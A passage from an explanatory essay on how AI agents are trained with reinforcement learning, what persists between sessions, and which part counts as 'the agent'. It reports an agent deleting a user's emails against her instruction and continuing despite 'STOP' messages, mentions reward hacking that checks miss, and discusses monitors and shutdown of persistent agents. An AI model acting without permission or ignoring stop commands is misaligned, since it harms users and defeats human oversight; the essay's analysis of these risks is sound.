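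Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, has the same limit, but it gets the model into the right format. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek wrote prompts that told the model to make tool calls in the middle of its reasoning. The model did this unreliably, but occasional success was enough, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a good run once the model has produced one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* adds that datasets of examples to imitate depend on particular versions of tools and generalise badly when the tools change.

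### Reinforcement learning over whole runs

In reinforcement learning, the harness carries out what the model produces. The training software sets a task, lets the run continue to its end and scores the whole trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of actions and observations, with a reward $R(\tau)$. The reward might be 1 if a program's tests pass and 0 if they fail. The aim is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

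where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the runs that the policy $\pi_\theta$ could produce, weighted by how probable they are. With rewards of 1 and 0, $J$ is the success rate.

To raise $J$, the software needs its gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast $J$ would change if that weight increased slightly. The probability of a run is a product of the model's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the part that belongs to the environment drops out of the gradient because it does not contain $\theta$. This leaves

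$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The training software raises the probability of each action in a run, given the history $h_t$ in which it occurred, in proportion to the reward for the whole run. The formula uses the logarithm of the probability, as in pretraining, but the tokens now come from the model's own attempts. Because the formula contains no description of the environment, the software doesn't need to model how compilers or booking sites work and only has to run the attempt and record the score.

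### One update worked through

Take eight attempts at the same task, of which two succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2's training subtracts this mean from each reward to get what engineers call the advantage:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

Each success gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The original version of this method, GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation, here 0.433, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. Subtracting the mean makes individual updates less noisy without changing the direction of the average update.

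A simple made-up example shows how these numbers change a weight. After editing a file, an agent either runs the tests or immediately reports success. A single weight $w$ controls the choice, and the probability of running the tests is $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At the start $w = 0$, so the probability is 50 per cent. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $w$ is then +0.5 for running the tests and −0.5 for reporting success immediately.

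| After the edit, the agent | Attempts | Outcome | Attempts × advantage × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests | 2 | Success | 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = +0.75 |
| Ran the tests | 2 | Failure | 2 × (−0.25) × 0.5 = −0.25 |
| Reported at once | 4 | Failure | 4 × (−0.25) × (−0.5) = +0.50 |

The sum is +1.00, and dividing by the eight attempts gives +0.125. With a step size of 1, $w$ rises to 0.125, and the probability of running the tests rises from 50 to 53.1 per cent. If attempts with testing kept succeeding half the time and attempts without it always failed, about 30 such updates would bring the probability to 90 per cent, without anyone having to write a rule that tells the agent to test its work.

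In a real model, one update changes billions of weights by tiny amounts. DeepSeek's version also limits how far a single update can move a token's probability, and it can penalise drift from a reference copy of the model. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of successful attempts when the preceding text is similar. This includes tool calls in a valid format, rereading a file after a failed test, and the decision to stop.

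Training also reinforces whatever else the model did in the successful attempts. If the nine-step bug fix were one of the two successes, its mistaken edit would get the same +0.75 as the correct one, because the score covers the whole run. Over many runs, the mistaken edit should appear more often among the failures, and the updates then make it less likely. Unhelpful habits that don't lower the reward can persist, as can cheating that the check doesn't catch.

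If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. The same goes for eight successes. With a success rate of $p$, a group of eight contains both outcomes with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 90 per cent for $p = 0.25$ but only 8 per cent for $p = 0.01$. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that are difficult for the model but within its reach.

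### Building the tasks

DeepSeek describes a training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. The verification system makes automated training possible, since people could not grade millions of attempts. The best tasks are hard to solve but easy to check.

In one example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the agent must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost under 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the afternoon ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. The agent has to search a huge number of combinations, using tools such as one that lists all hotels in a city, but a short program can check a finished plan.

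An AI agent built these environments too. It filled a database, wrote the tools, proposed a simple task with a solution and a checking program, and then made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in a hundred attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. In a sample of 50 synthesised tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12 per cent at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62 per cent.

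DeepSeek built programming tasks from GitHub bug reports that had a known fix. It kept a task's environment only if applying the fix there made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before. The model trained on about 85,000 programming, search and data-analysis tasks, more than half of which were search tasks.

By September 2026, DeepSeek had a more elaborate process for creating V4.1-Flash's training tasks. One agent picks a starting point in a software project and designs the task. Another sets up the files and removes traces that could give away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their runs for problems, including ways to pass the check without doing the work. If the inspector finds faults, a repair agent corrects them and the task goes through inspection again. The company also trains the model to write better tasks, rewarding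 it for their difficulty and correctness.

### How much training, and what it gained

Developers report the scale of training in different units, so their figures are hard to compare. An environment is a reusable setting for tasks. A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually virtual, where the model makes one attempt at a task, so a single task can use thousands of sandboxes during training. *Tmax* (2026), an open research project on agents that work in a command-line terminal, used 13,565 environments. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, ran tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, according to its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek needed millions at once for V4.1-Flash. Moonshot AI used 51 million sandboxes for its model Kimi K3, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

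The spending has grown as well. DeepSeek put the reinforcement-learning budget for V3.2 at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining.

In its cleanest experiment on the gains, DeepSeek started from the version of V3.2 that had only imitated examples. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone, such as the trip to Hangzhou, substantially improved its results on three tests of tool use. A related model whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code did not improve on those tests. Evidently, skill at acting learned on one kind of task does not always carry over to another. But V3.2's training had included none of the tests' environments or tools, so the gains from the synthetic tasks were not just memorised procedures.

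*Tmax* found wider transfer. Training in the terminal also improved results in other harnesses, on bug repair and even on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The reward depended only on the outcome, and the 9-billion-parameter model had the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 among open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of software engineering, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent for its predecessor. DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm after pretraining and credits "essentially all" of the gains at this stage to better data and environments. Comparing the two scores cannot confirm this, because V4.1-Flash also had a new architecture and new pretraining data. Kimi K3 scored 42.0 per cent on SWE-Marathon, compared with 35.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5. These scores also don't show how much the 51 million sandboxes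 helped K3, because they measure whole models and no one has published a version of K3 trained without the sandboxes.

Most of this training covers short jobs. *Tev* (2026) criticises existing collections of coding and terminal tasks because each task is about the size of one proposed code change or one working session, and because a test suite limits how complex a task can be. An agent that works on a project for weeks therefore relies on habits that its developers mostly reinforced over much shorter jobs.

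### Whether agency has moved into the weights

In *Critique of Agent Model* (2026), Eric Xing and colleagues ask how much of the agent is still in the harness after the model has been trained. They call a system agentic if its competence comes from workflows that engineers have built around the model, and agentive if it has its own internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They argue that only agentive systems have genuine agency and can operate in the open world.

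Decision-making has largely moved into the model. AutoGPT and similar projects of 2023 depended on prompts and workflows designed by their programmers. Moonshot AI trained Kimi-Researcher without workflow templates, as a single model that learns planning, perception and tool use together from complete trajectories. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the same company, describes a self-directed system that divides a task into parts and works on them in parallel. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash in several harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenCode, so that its skill would not depend on any one of them. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 did as well with a bare command line as in Claude Code, which also suggests a shift from the harness to the model.

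An agent's self-regulation comes partly from its harness, which sets permissions and spending limits, and partly from training, which determines when the model stops to check its work. Through training, V3.2 picked up a habit of repeatedly verifying its results, which often made runs too long for its context of 128,000 tokens.

An agent's goals still come mostly from outside the model. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, an essay by two philosophers, based an argument for safety on this. It describes agents whose goals are written in natural language and stored where people can read them. The task in the prompt is still a goal of this kind. But a model trained on thousands of bug fixes also tends to keep going until the tests pass, and no file lists this tendency as a goal. The reward function doesn't list it either, because that function is part of the training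 software and is absent when a customer runs the model.

In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes, the *Critique* requires an agent to learn by updating its own parameters from experience in deployment. Current agents fall well short of this. DeepSeek turns failures that its employees report into new training environments, so experience does affect later weights. But the company runs that process, and the weights of the model that failed stay the same. Van Duijn and colleagues are less strict and count adaptation during use, without any change to the weights, as a form of learning.

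By the five criteria, today's systems are agentive in part of their decision-making and agentic in most other respects. The criteria are weak because the same behaviour can often come from either the harness or the model's training. A programmer can make the harness run the tests after every edit, or training can make the model do so, and nobody could tell which it was on an ordinary bug. The difference appears in situations the harness's programmer did not foresee, such as a project whose tests delete live data. A harness with a fixed rule would run them anyway, while a trained model may notice a warning and not run them. This gives Xing and colleagues a good reason to care where a skill is located, but it doesn't show that a system whose rules are outside the model fails to act.

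### Butlin's argument from learning

According to Butlin, an entity is an agent if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, and if that learning was sensitive to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value when it helps bring about good results later in an episode of interaction.

Butlin compares two systems from the 2010s. AlexNet learned to label photographs, and after each one the training software gave it the correct label. Its answer did not affect which photograph came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the score. Some moves in these games earn no points immediately but are needed to reach a position where many points are available, and DQN's learning method gives such moves credit for the later points. Butlin concludes that DQN is an agent and AlexNet isn't. In 2022, he grouped language models with AlexNet because they learned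 to predict text, and their predictions did not affect what came next in it.

Current training changes that conclusion. Reading a test file earns no reward itself, but it makes a correct edit more likely, and when the edit is rewarded, the update also makes the model more likely to read test files. The update uses only the final score and does not represent which action led to which outcome. Butlin's treatment of Monte Carlo control suggests that this does not rule out agency. That method also learns from the total reward that follows an action, and he accepts it because the consequences of actions still influence the reward and, through it, the learning. He also holds that a system remains an agent after engineers stop its learning, because its past learning still explains what it does, so a model with frozen weights can still be an agent.

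Butlin's criterion is hard to apply to some models that learn by copying others. He denies that a system is an agent if it merely learned, by supervised learning, to copy what a reinforcement learner does, even if it behaves identically. Kuaishou trained separate versions of KAT-Coder-V2 for five domains with reinforcement learning and then merged them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model produces its own attempts, and training adjusts its weights to bring the probability it gives each token closer to the one a teacher model would give. The student's outputs affect its later inputs, as in reinforcement learning, but the feedback specifies the right answer token by token, as in supervised learning. The five specialists count as agents on Butlin's view, but it is unclear whether a model that learned only from them would, even if it fixed bugs just as well.

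*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to calling the result of reinforcement learning an agent. Reinforcement learning and training on text both work by changing parameters, so using the word "agent" for the result of only one of them assumes what needs to be shown. The post recommends the neutral word "policy". This is sound advice for describing the file of weights. The objection is less of a problem for Butlin, who argues for his conclusion and applies it to running implementations, not to algorithms.

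Some accounts of agency ask for more than either criterion requires. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) claims that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that a system that searches ahead with a model of its environment may also act for reasons. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that agency in machines may need learning through contact with the physical world, because in simulated training a harness constructs everything the model receives. That description fits the invented hotels around Hangzhou well, but it fits a deployed coding agent less well, because the harness passes on test results that it did not determine.

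A model's training history is good evidence about what it will do, and reinforcement learning over whole runs is a good reason to expect purposeful behaviour. But defining an agent by its training history is awkward, because one of two identical weights files could count as an agent and the other not, only because they were trained differently.

### Why tools became agents

Some people had hoped that AI would give advice without acting on it. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that feared superintelligent machines with the wrong goals. He argued that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. A tool AI would likewise calculate which action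 best serves some purpose and show a person the result, with its reasoning and the alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation and carry out the action. Karnofsky expected a tool AI to be much safer than an agent and nearly as useful.

In today's systems, a permission setting can determine whether a model is a tool, in Karnofsky's sense, or an agent. A system with the same weights is a tool if a person has to approve every call and an agent if nobody does.

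The essayist Gwern Branwen explained in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) why people would choose the second setting. His first argument is that a person who has to approve each step is slow and expensive, so whoever removes that person gains an advantage over competitors. Hu and colleagues' runs averaged 104 steps. At half a minute per approval, a person would spend 52 minutes on a run of that length, much of it on commands that only display a file.

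Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, even at tasks that only require an answer. An agent can choose which data to look at, which calculation to run next and when to stop. The results for V3.2 support this argument. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the model scored 25.1 per cent on its own and 40.8 per cent as an agent with a search tool. GPT-5's score rose from 26.3 to 35.2 per cent. Some of that gain may come from finding published answers, but a human researcher would also begin by looking things up. Even developers who wanted only a better question-answering tool would therefore have had a reason to train an agent.

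Karnofsky was right that the tool was possible, and for some years chatbots were close to it. But he underestimated how much usefulness would depend on the second step.

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues revived the alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They doubt that taking away the tools is enough, because imitating people and training by reward may both leave goals in the weights, including a drive for self-preservation. Their "Scientist AI" would be trained differently. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would aim to be accurate about the world and have no preference about what happens in it. They propose using it for research and as a guard on agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes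 serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. DeepSeek's engineers list containing the misbehaviour of increasingly capable agents among the main difficulties of training at scale, which suggests some demand for such a guard.

Gwern's economic argument also applies to this proposal. A company that sells only answers would compete with companies that sell finished work, and the guard has a better commercial prospect because it lets customers keep their agents. The proposal also has a technical difficulty, since anyone could put a Scientist AI in a harness that prompts it at every pass for the command most likely to fix a bug. The loop would pursue a goal even though the model had none of its own. Without practice in long runs, the model would probably be worse at them than one trained in millions of sandboxes. Someone who wanted an agent would have little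 reason to build one this way while they could download the weights of Kimi K3.

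## What lasts between sessions, and which part is the agent

Customers use agents on projects that last for weeks, but the model's weights don't change in that time. Whatever an agent finds out has to be stored outside the weights. Most of it is ordinary text that people can edit, lose or copy, which makes it hard to say which part is the agent.

### What carries over

Within a run, the context carries all information from one step to the next. But it has a maximum length, and models recall information from it less accurately as the number of tokens grows, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot". This happens partly because attention relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. A context of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion pairs, a hundred times as many as one of 10,000.

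Compaction is engineers' term for summarising a full context. Claude Code sends the history to the model and asks for a summary, which typically keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops old tool output. It then continues the run with the summary and the five most recently opened files. A milder method deletes only old tool results.

Let $c(h)$ be the summary of a history $h$. Because a summary is shorter than the history, many different histories can have the same one. For two such histories $h$ and $h'$,

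$$c(h) = c(h') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(h)) = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(h'))$$

so after compaction the model has the same probability of taking each action in both cases. If $h$ contains the sentence "ask me before you delete anything", $h'$ doesn't, and the summary leaves it out, the sentence has no further effect.

This happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, in February 2026. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The summary omitted her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails. A leftover instruction in the agent's files may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety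 director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find there, and that she wondered whether she had missed one.

Text outlasts a run if some software writes it to a disk. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents commands that let a model view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a folder, `/memories`. The customer's software runs these commands, so the customer decides where the files are stored and can change them. When the tool is on, the context includes an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and a warning in capitals, "ASSUME INTERRUPTION". OpenClaw's *Memory* describes a similar system, with a dated log for each day and an optional file for long-term facts. According to OpenClaw, the software also gives the model an extra turn shortly before compaction, which the user does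 not see, with a reminder to save notes.

Such notes can support very long tasks. When Claude played a Pokémon game, it kept a tally of its Pokémon's training over thousands of steps, along with maps and notes on which attacks worked. After each context reset, it read the notes and continued.

Access to accounts also outlasts a run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted service, which keeps the access tokens for many outside services in a vault that the model's code cannot reach. When the model makes a tool call, a separate program fetches the right token and contacts the service. The model can therefore use an account without having the token in its context, and the next run can use the same account.

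Unfinished work can be a line in a checklist, a half-edited file, a program the agent started that is still running, or a scheduled job that will start the next run.

### One session ends and another begins

Anthropic's engineers, quoted in VentureBeat, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". To address this, they have the first session create a list of features to build, a progress log and a start-up script. Each later session reads these files, works on one feature and updates the log. According to a summary of a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026), the team stored the feature list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text.

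Suppose that the agent that repaired the expiry check in `auth.ts` has a second job, a password reset by email. Before the first session ends, the model emits a tool call that saves this note:

```
Done: expiry check in auth.ts. All 12 tests pass.
Next: password reset. The form exists, the email does not.
Blocked: git push needs approval.
```

The next morning the user types "carry on". The harness opens a fresh context with its general instructions, the tool descriptions and those two words. The model emits a call to list the memory folder, then one to read the note, then one to run the tests. All 12 tests pass, and the model starts on the email.

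| From the first session | Where it was | In the second session |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected line in `auth.ts` | On the disk | Still there |
| The plan to build the password reset | In the note | Back in the context once the model reads the note |
| Access to the team's code store | In the credential vault | Still valid |
| The wrong first edit, and the reason it failed | Only in the context | Gone |
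| The user's remark that reset links should last one hour | Only in the context | Gone |

The fourth row could matter within minutes, because reset links expire too and this project stores expiry times in seconds. The model found that out in the first session when a test failed, but it isn't in the note, so the model may well compare seconds with milliseconds again.

A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one. If the first session had wrongly recorded a feature as finished, every later session would start from that claim. Anthropic therefore recommends marking a feature complete only after testing it end to end.

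Information lost from the context can sometimes be recovered. Anthropic's hosted service writes every event of a session to a log outside the context, and the harness can fetch earlier parts of it. If the harness crashes, a new one loads the log and resumes from the last event. The software could have recovered Yue's instruction from such a log, but only if something had prompted it to look.

### The weights as the agent

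In everyday speech, people treat the model as the agent, saying that Claude fixed a bug or that GPT-5 booked a flight. This has some merit, since the weights supply most of the skill. When Liu and Han switched models on their hardest bugs, twice as many outcomes changed as when they switched harnesses.

Few philosophers defend this answer. David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a person in a chat is not talking to the model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his reasons. A model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. It does not change during a conversation, while whatever the user is talking to apparently does. Its behaviour also differs so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

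A more direct objection applies to agents. An agent observes the effects of one action before it chooses the next, and those observations are in the history $h_t$, not in the weights. The weights determine how a run will respond to a failed test, but they never record the test's result.

### A single run as the agent

Chalmers's own answer is the thread, which is roughly a conversation considered as one continuing thing. He defines it as a series of running instances of a model, each of which receives the previous instance's conversational history as its context. The definition doesn't depend on hardware, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor handles many conversations at once.

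Chalmers calls the result a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that one can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. This is a low standard. Chalmers admits that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment would meet it, in a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025).

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. In his view, nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be a mind, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the calculation of one token to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the key-value cache connects them far more richly. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers, for a total of about 8.2 million numbers. Some of these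 numbers represent plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the line's first word.

The reply is less decisive than these numbers suggest, because a machine with the same weights can recompute the cache from the transcript almost exactly, so the cache adds no information to the two together. It does show detailed causal links between earlier and later steps. Even Birch's thin connection is enough for acting, since the loop only requires the next choice to depend on the last result.

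Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about what happens when a service switches models during a conversation. The new model cannot use the old model's cache and has to build its own from the text. If the switch comes after the words "His hunger", the plan to end on "rabbit" is lost, and the new model may end on "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that one mind has replaced another, whereas Chalmers holds that the thread continues. Congdon considers a more extreme case, in which two companies' models alternate at every token. He expects that the text would still make sense, although he has not tried it, and concludes that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of single tokens. But if he is right about the text, the alternating models could also still fix a bug, which suggests that a shared history keeps a course of action coherent better than Congdon allows.

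Treating each run as a separate agent is awkward, because it means the agent that repaired `auth.ts` ceased to exist that evening and a different one started on the password reset, although the user typed "carry on". Compaction also makes the boundary unclear, because a summary is not the conversational history that Chalmers's definition mentions. If a summary is close enough, then perhaps the note in the memory folder is too, and the thread extends over every session that loads it.

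### Weights, harness and memory together

Engineers usually use "agent" to mean the whole system, including the model, its tools and its memory. Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". If the memory counts as part of the agent, the agent that resumes a project on Tuesday is the same one that worked on it on Monday.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that even this assembly struggles to count as an agent in the normal sense. Before asking whether something plans or reasons, they say, one must be able to pick it out and find it again. They set four conditions:

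- Identifiability: an observer can tell what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment or to other agents.
- Continuity: it remains the same agent from moment to moment within a session.
- Persistence: it remains the same agent across separate sessions, and small disturbances do not transform it.
- Consistency: its descriptions, goals and actions do not contradict each other.

They trace the problem to the language model. It keeps no state between queries, its outputs are partly random, small changes in wording can greatly change its behaviour, and it receives information about the world only as tokens. In their view, adding parts does not fix this. Memory files are simply more context, which the model may contradict. Two agents can share one model and have partly overlapping memories, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system. A tool that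 the agent wrote for itself could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings.

The argument from statelessness is the weakest of these. A program file keeps no state either, but a running program does, because it has working memory and can write to a disk. An assembly with a log and a folder of notes has state in the same way. Because that state is text, it is easy to tamper with, unlike a person's.

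Randomness is a matter of degree, as Perrier and Bennett partly concede when they call for measurement. In Liu and Han's tests, switching the model changed twice as many outcomes as repeating a run with nothing changed. By this measure, a system's runs resemble each other more than they resemble another system's, though solving the same bugs is only a small part of being the same agent.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. In Yue's inbox, the loss of one sentence turned an assistant that made suggestions into one that deleted emails, even though the weights and harness stayed the same. Perrier and Bennett suspect that this sensitivity comes with versatility, and that a system rigid enough to be fully stable would be less useful.

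They also consider the objection that people and companies change too. They answer that a company stays the same company because reliable legal practices make it so. An account number, a log that nobody can alter and a fixed set of credentials could similarly do for an agent what a commercial register does for a company. The agent's identity would then depend on records that people keep.

### The character as the agent

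Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a language model continues text. If the text describes a helpful assistant talking to a user, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. The model in effect plays a part. It resembles an improvising actor more than a scripted one, because it never settles on a single character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot has no object in mind, just as it has no secret number in mind in Barandiaran and Almendros's test. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

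Shanahan and colleagues describe the model together with the sampling software as a simulator with "no agency of its own", whose characters only appear to have goals. They therefore do not call the character an agent, but they concede that the distinction looks "a little moot" once a role-playing model can send emails. Deleting an inbox has the same effect whether the software wanted to delete it or played a character who did.

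Others take the character more seriously. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against Birch's claim that characters exist only in the user's imagination. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) says that under Anthropic's persona selection model, the proposed object of moral consideration is the assistant character rather than the underlying language model.

The evidence has also changed since 2023. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before fine-tuning, and companies now deliberately train models to have one character. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that had models play 275 roles and compared their internal activity. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. In a conversation where the model had drifted into a mystical character who claims to be conscious,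 they edited the cached results for the model's own earlier answers but left the text unchanged. They asked the model ten times who it was. With the original cache, it replied each time that it was a "ghost in the machine", and with the edited cache, that it was a language model. The result is preliminary and covers one model, but it suggests that a character is a physical feature of a run and more than a reader's impression.

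Beckmann and Butlin draw two possible views from this. On the first, a mind is a stretch of a single conversation during which one character is active. On the second, it is the machinery in a model that produces a character, so the same mind is present wherever that machinery is active. If training ever removed every character except the assistant, the second view would imply one mind per model and come close to identifying that mind with the model itself.

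As accounts of agents, both views leave out too much. If the character changes in the middle of a run, the task, context and permissions stay in place, so the new character starts with the old one's plans. A character can also nearly disappear while the work continues. Congdon points out that a user can tell a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. Much of a coding agent's run looks similar, with fifty commands in a row and hardly a sentence in any character's voice.

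### Three cases

Suppose first that a provider uses one weights file for 10,000 runs at once. The runs belong to 400 customers, each with 25 runs and one memory folder. If the weights are the agent, there is one agent doing 10,000 things, and it may have accepted opposite claims from two users. If each run is an agent, there are 10,000. If the assembly is the agent, there are 400. If the character is the agent, there is either one or 10,000, depending on whether the same character in two conversations counts once or twice. If 50 of the runs drift from the assistant into a second character, those last two counts become two and 10,050.

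The second case is a customer who moves a memory folder from an old model to a new one, which takes a minute because the files are text. On the weights view, the old agent is gone. On the run view, a move made between sessions makes no difference, because the next session would have been a new agent anyway. If the move happened during a session, Chalmers would disagree with Beckmann and Butlin about its effect. The assembly keeps its notes, accounts and tasks, but its policy changes. Anthropic gives an example of how much that can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when its context was nearly full, so engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit in the same harness, so the resets were useless. The character may continue if the new model's training produces a similar one, but not if a character is the machinery of one particular model.

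In the third case, someone copies a run midway and lets both copies continue. This is an ordinary feature in chats. *Conversations in Space* (2026) tested an interface with 24 people over five days in which conversations can branch and every branch stays usable. The software copies the history, but random draws soon make the branches differ. If the next step is a choice between two actions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both copies choose the same one with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The chance that they agree on ten such choices in a row is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent.

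Both copies count as successors of the original run under Chalmers's definition, which doesn't favor either one. They cannot both be identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed people who divide in this way and concluded that identity matters less than the continuity each successor has with the past. If the agent is the assembly, the number of agents depends on what else was copied. Copies with separate folders and disks are two agents, while copies that share a folder are arguably one agent with two runs, which can overwrite each other's notes. In either case, both copies act in the same outside world, so they may both pay the same invoice.

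| Candidate | 10,000 runs on one weights file | One memory moved to newer weights | One run copied midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One agent | A new agent | Still one agent |
| Single run | 10,000 agents | A new agent at the next session in any case; disputed if the switch comes mid-run | Two agents with a shared past |
| Weights, harness and memory | 400 agents, one per customer | Unclear: same records, different policy | Two if the memory is copied, arguably one if it is shared |
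| Character | One or 10,000 | The same if the new model presents it, new if it belongs to the old model's machinery | One or two |

None of the candidates gives a satisfactory answer in every column. Only a run observes a result and then chooses again, so the run is what acts, in the working sense of "agent". The assembly is the reason Tuesday's run takes up Monday's project, and it is what a customer sets up and pays for. Calling the assembly the agent is harmless as long as everyone remembers that it does nothing between sessions. Beckmann and Butlin cite a proposal to count language models at different levels for different purposes, and this seems right for agents too.

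### Stopping "the agent"

The choice of level matters when someone wants to stop an agent. Yue typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent continued. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that it deleted hundreds of emails and that she had to intervene physically. A message to an agent only adds text to the model's context, and the harness may not pass it on during a run. Ending the harness's process works better, because then nothing queries the model or executes its commands.

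Anthropic designed its hosted service so that any part can fail without losing the session. If the isolated machine where the agent runs its code dies, the harness reports an error to the model, which can request a new machine. If the harness dies, another can continue from the log. This helps a customer whose agent crashes overnight, but it also means that the task may resume after someone deliberately kills one process. To end the project, the customer has to close the session, cancel any scheduled restart, and then look for programs that the agent left running. Revoking the agent's credentials matters too. Anthropic warns that an attacker who obtains an agent's tokens can use them to start new sessions, which would not depend on the original run.

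In the case of the 400 customers, deleting the weights would stop 9,975 runs that belong to other people. It would also not be enough, because the memory folder would remain and its owner could connect it to another company's model the same afternoon.

Safety testers face a similar choice. A developer who tests a model with an empty memory learns about the weights and one harness. The assembly may behave differently after three months of notes. Yue's small test inbox shows how little a short trial can reveal about a long one. Testers would also have to examine the accumulated files and repeat the tests when the customer moves those files to a new model.

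If AI systems might have interests, what could count as harming them depends on which part is the agent. If the agent is the run, closing a session might harm it, and a busy provider closes thousands of sessions every minute. If the agent is the character, it continues after a session closes, but retraining the model to have a different personality might harm it.

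## How much deployed agents do on their own

In the bug-fix example, the agent could have published its code with a two-word command, but the harness's rules did not allow it, and the run ended with a report to the user. How autonomous that agent was depends on whether autonomy means capability (what it could do unaided), permissions (what it may do without asking) or use (what it does in practice). A capable model with strict permissions may do less on its own than a mediocre model that is allowed to delete a user's email without asking.

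Researchers use tests to measure what agents can do, product documentation to find out what they are allowed to do, and companies' logs to see how they are used. People often cite figures for one of these in arguments about another. For example, a headline about AI doing a week's work is usually based on a test of how difficult a task a model can complete, and the agent that passed the test may have run for only a few hours.

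### Starting without a request

A stored model does nothing until a program queries it, so no model strictly starts itself. In a chat, a person's message leads to the first query. When nobody has sent a message, ordinary software has to supply the prompt, which it can do on a schedule, after an event or as a periodic self-check.

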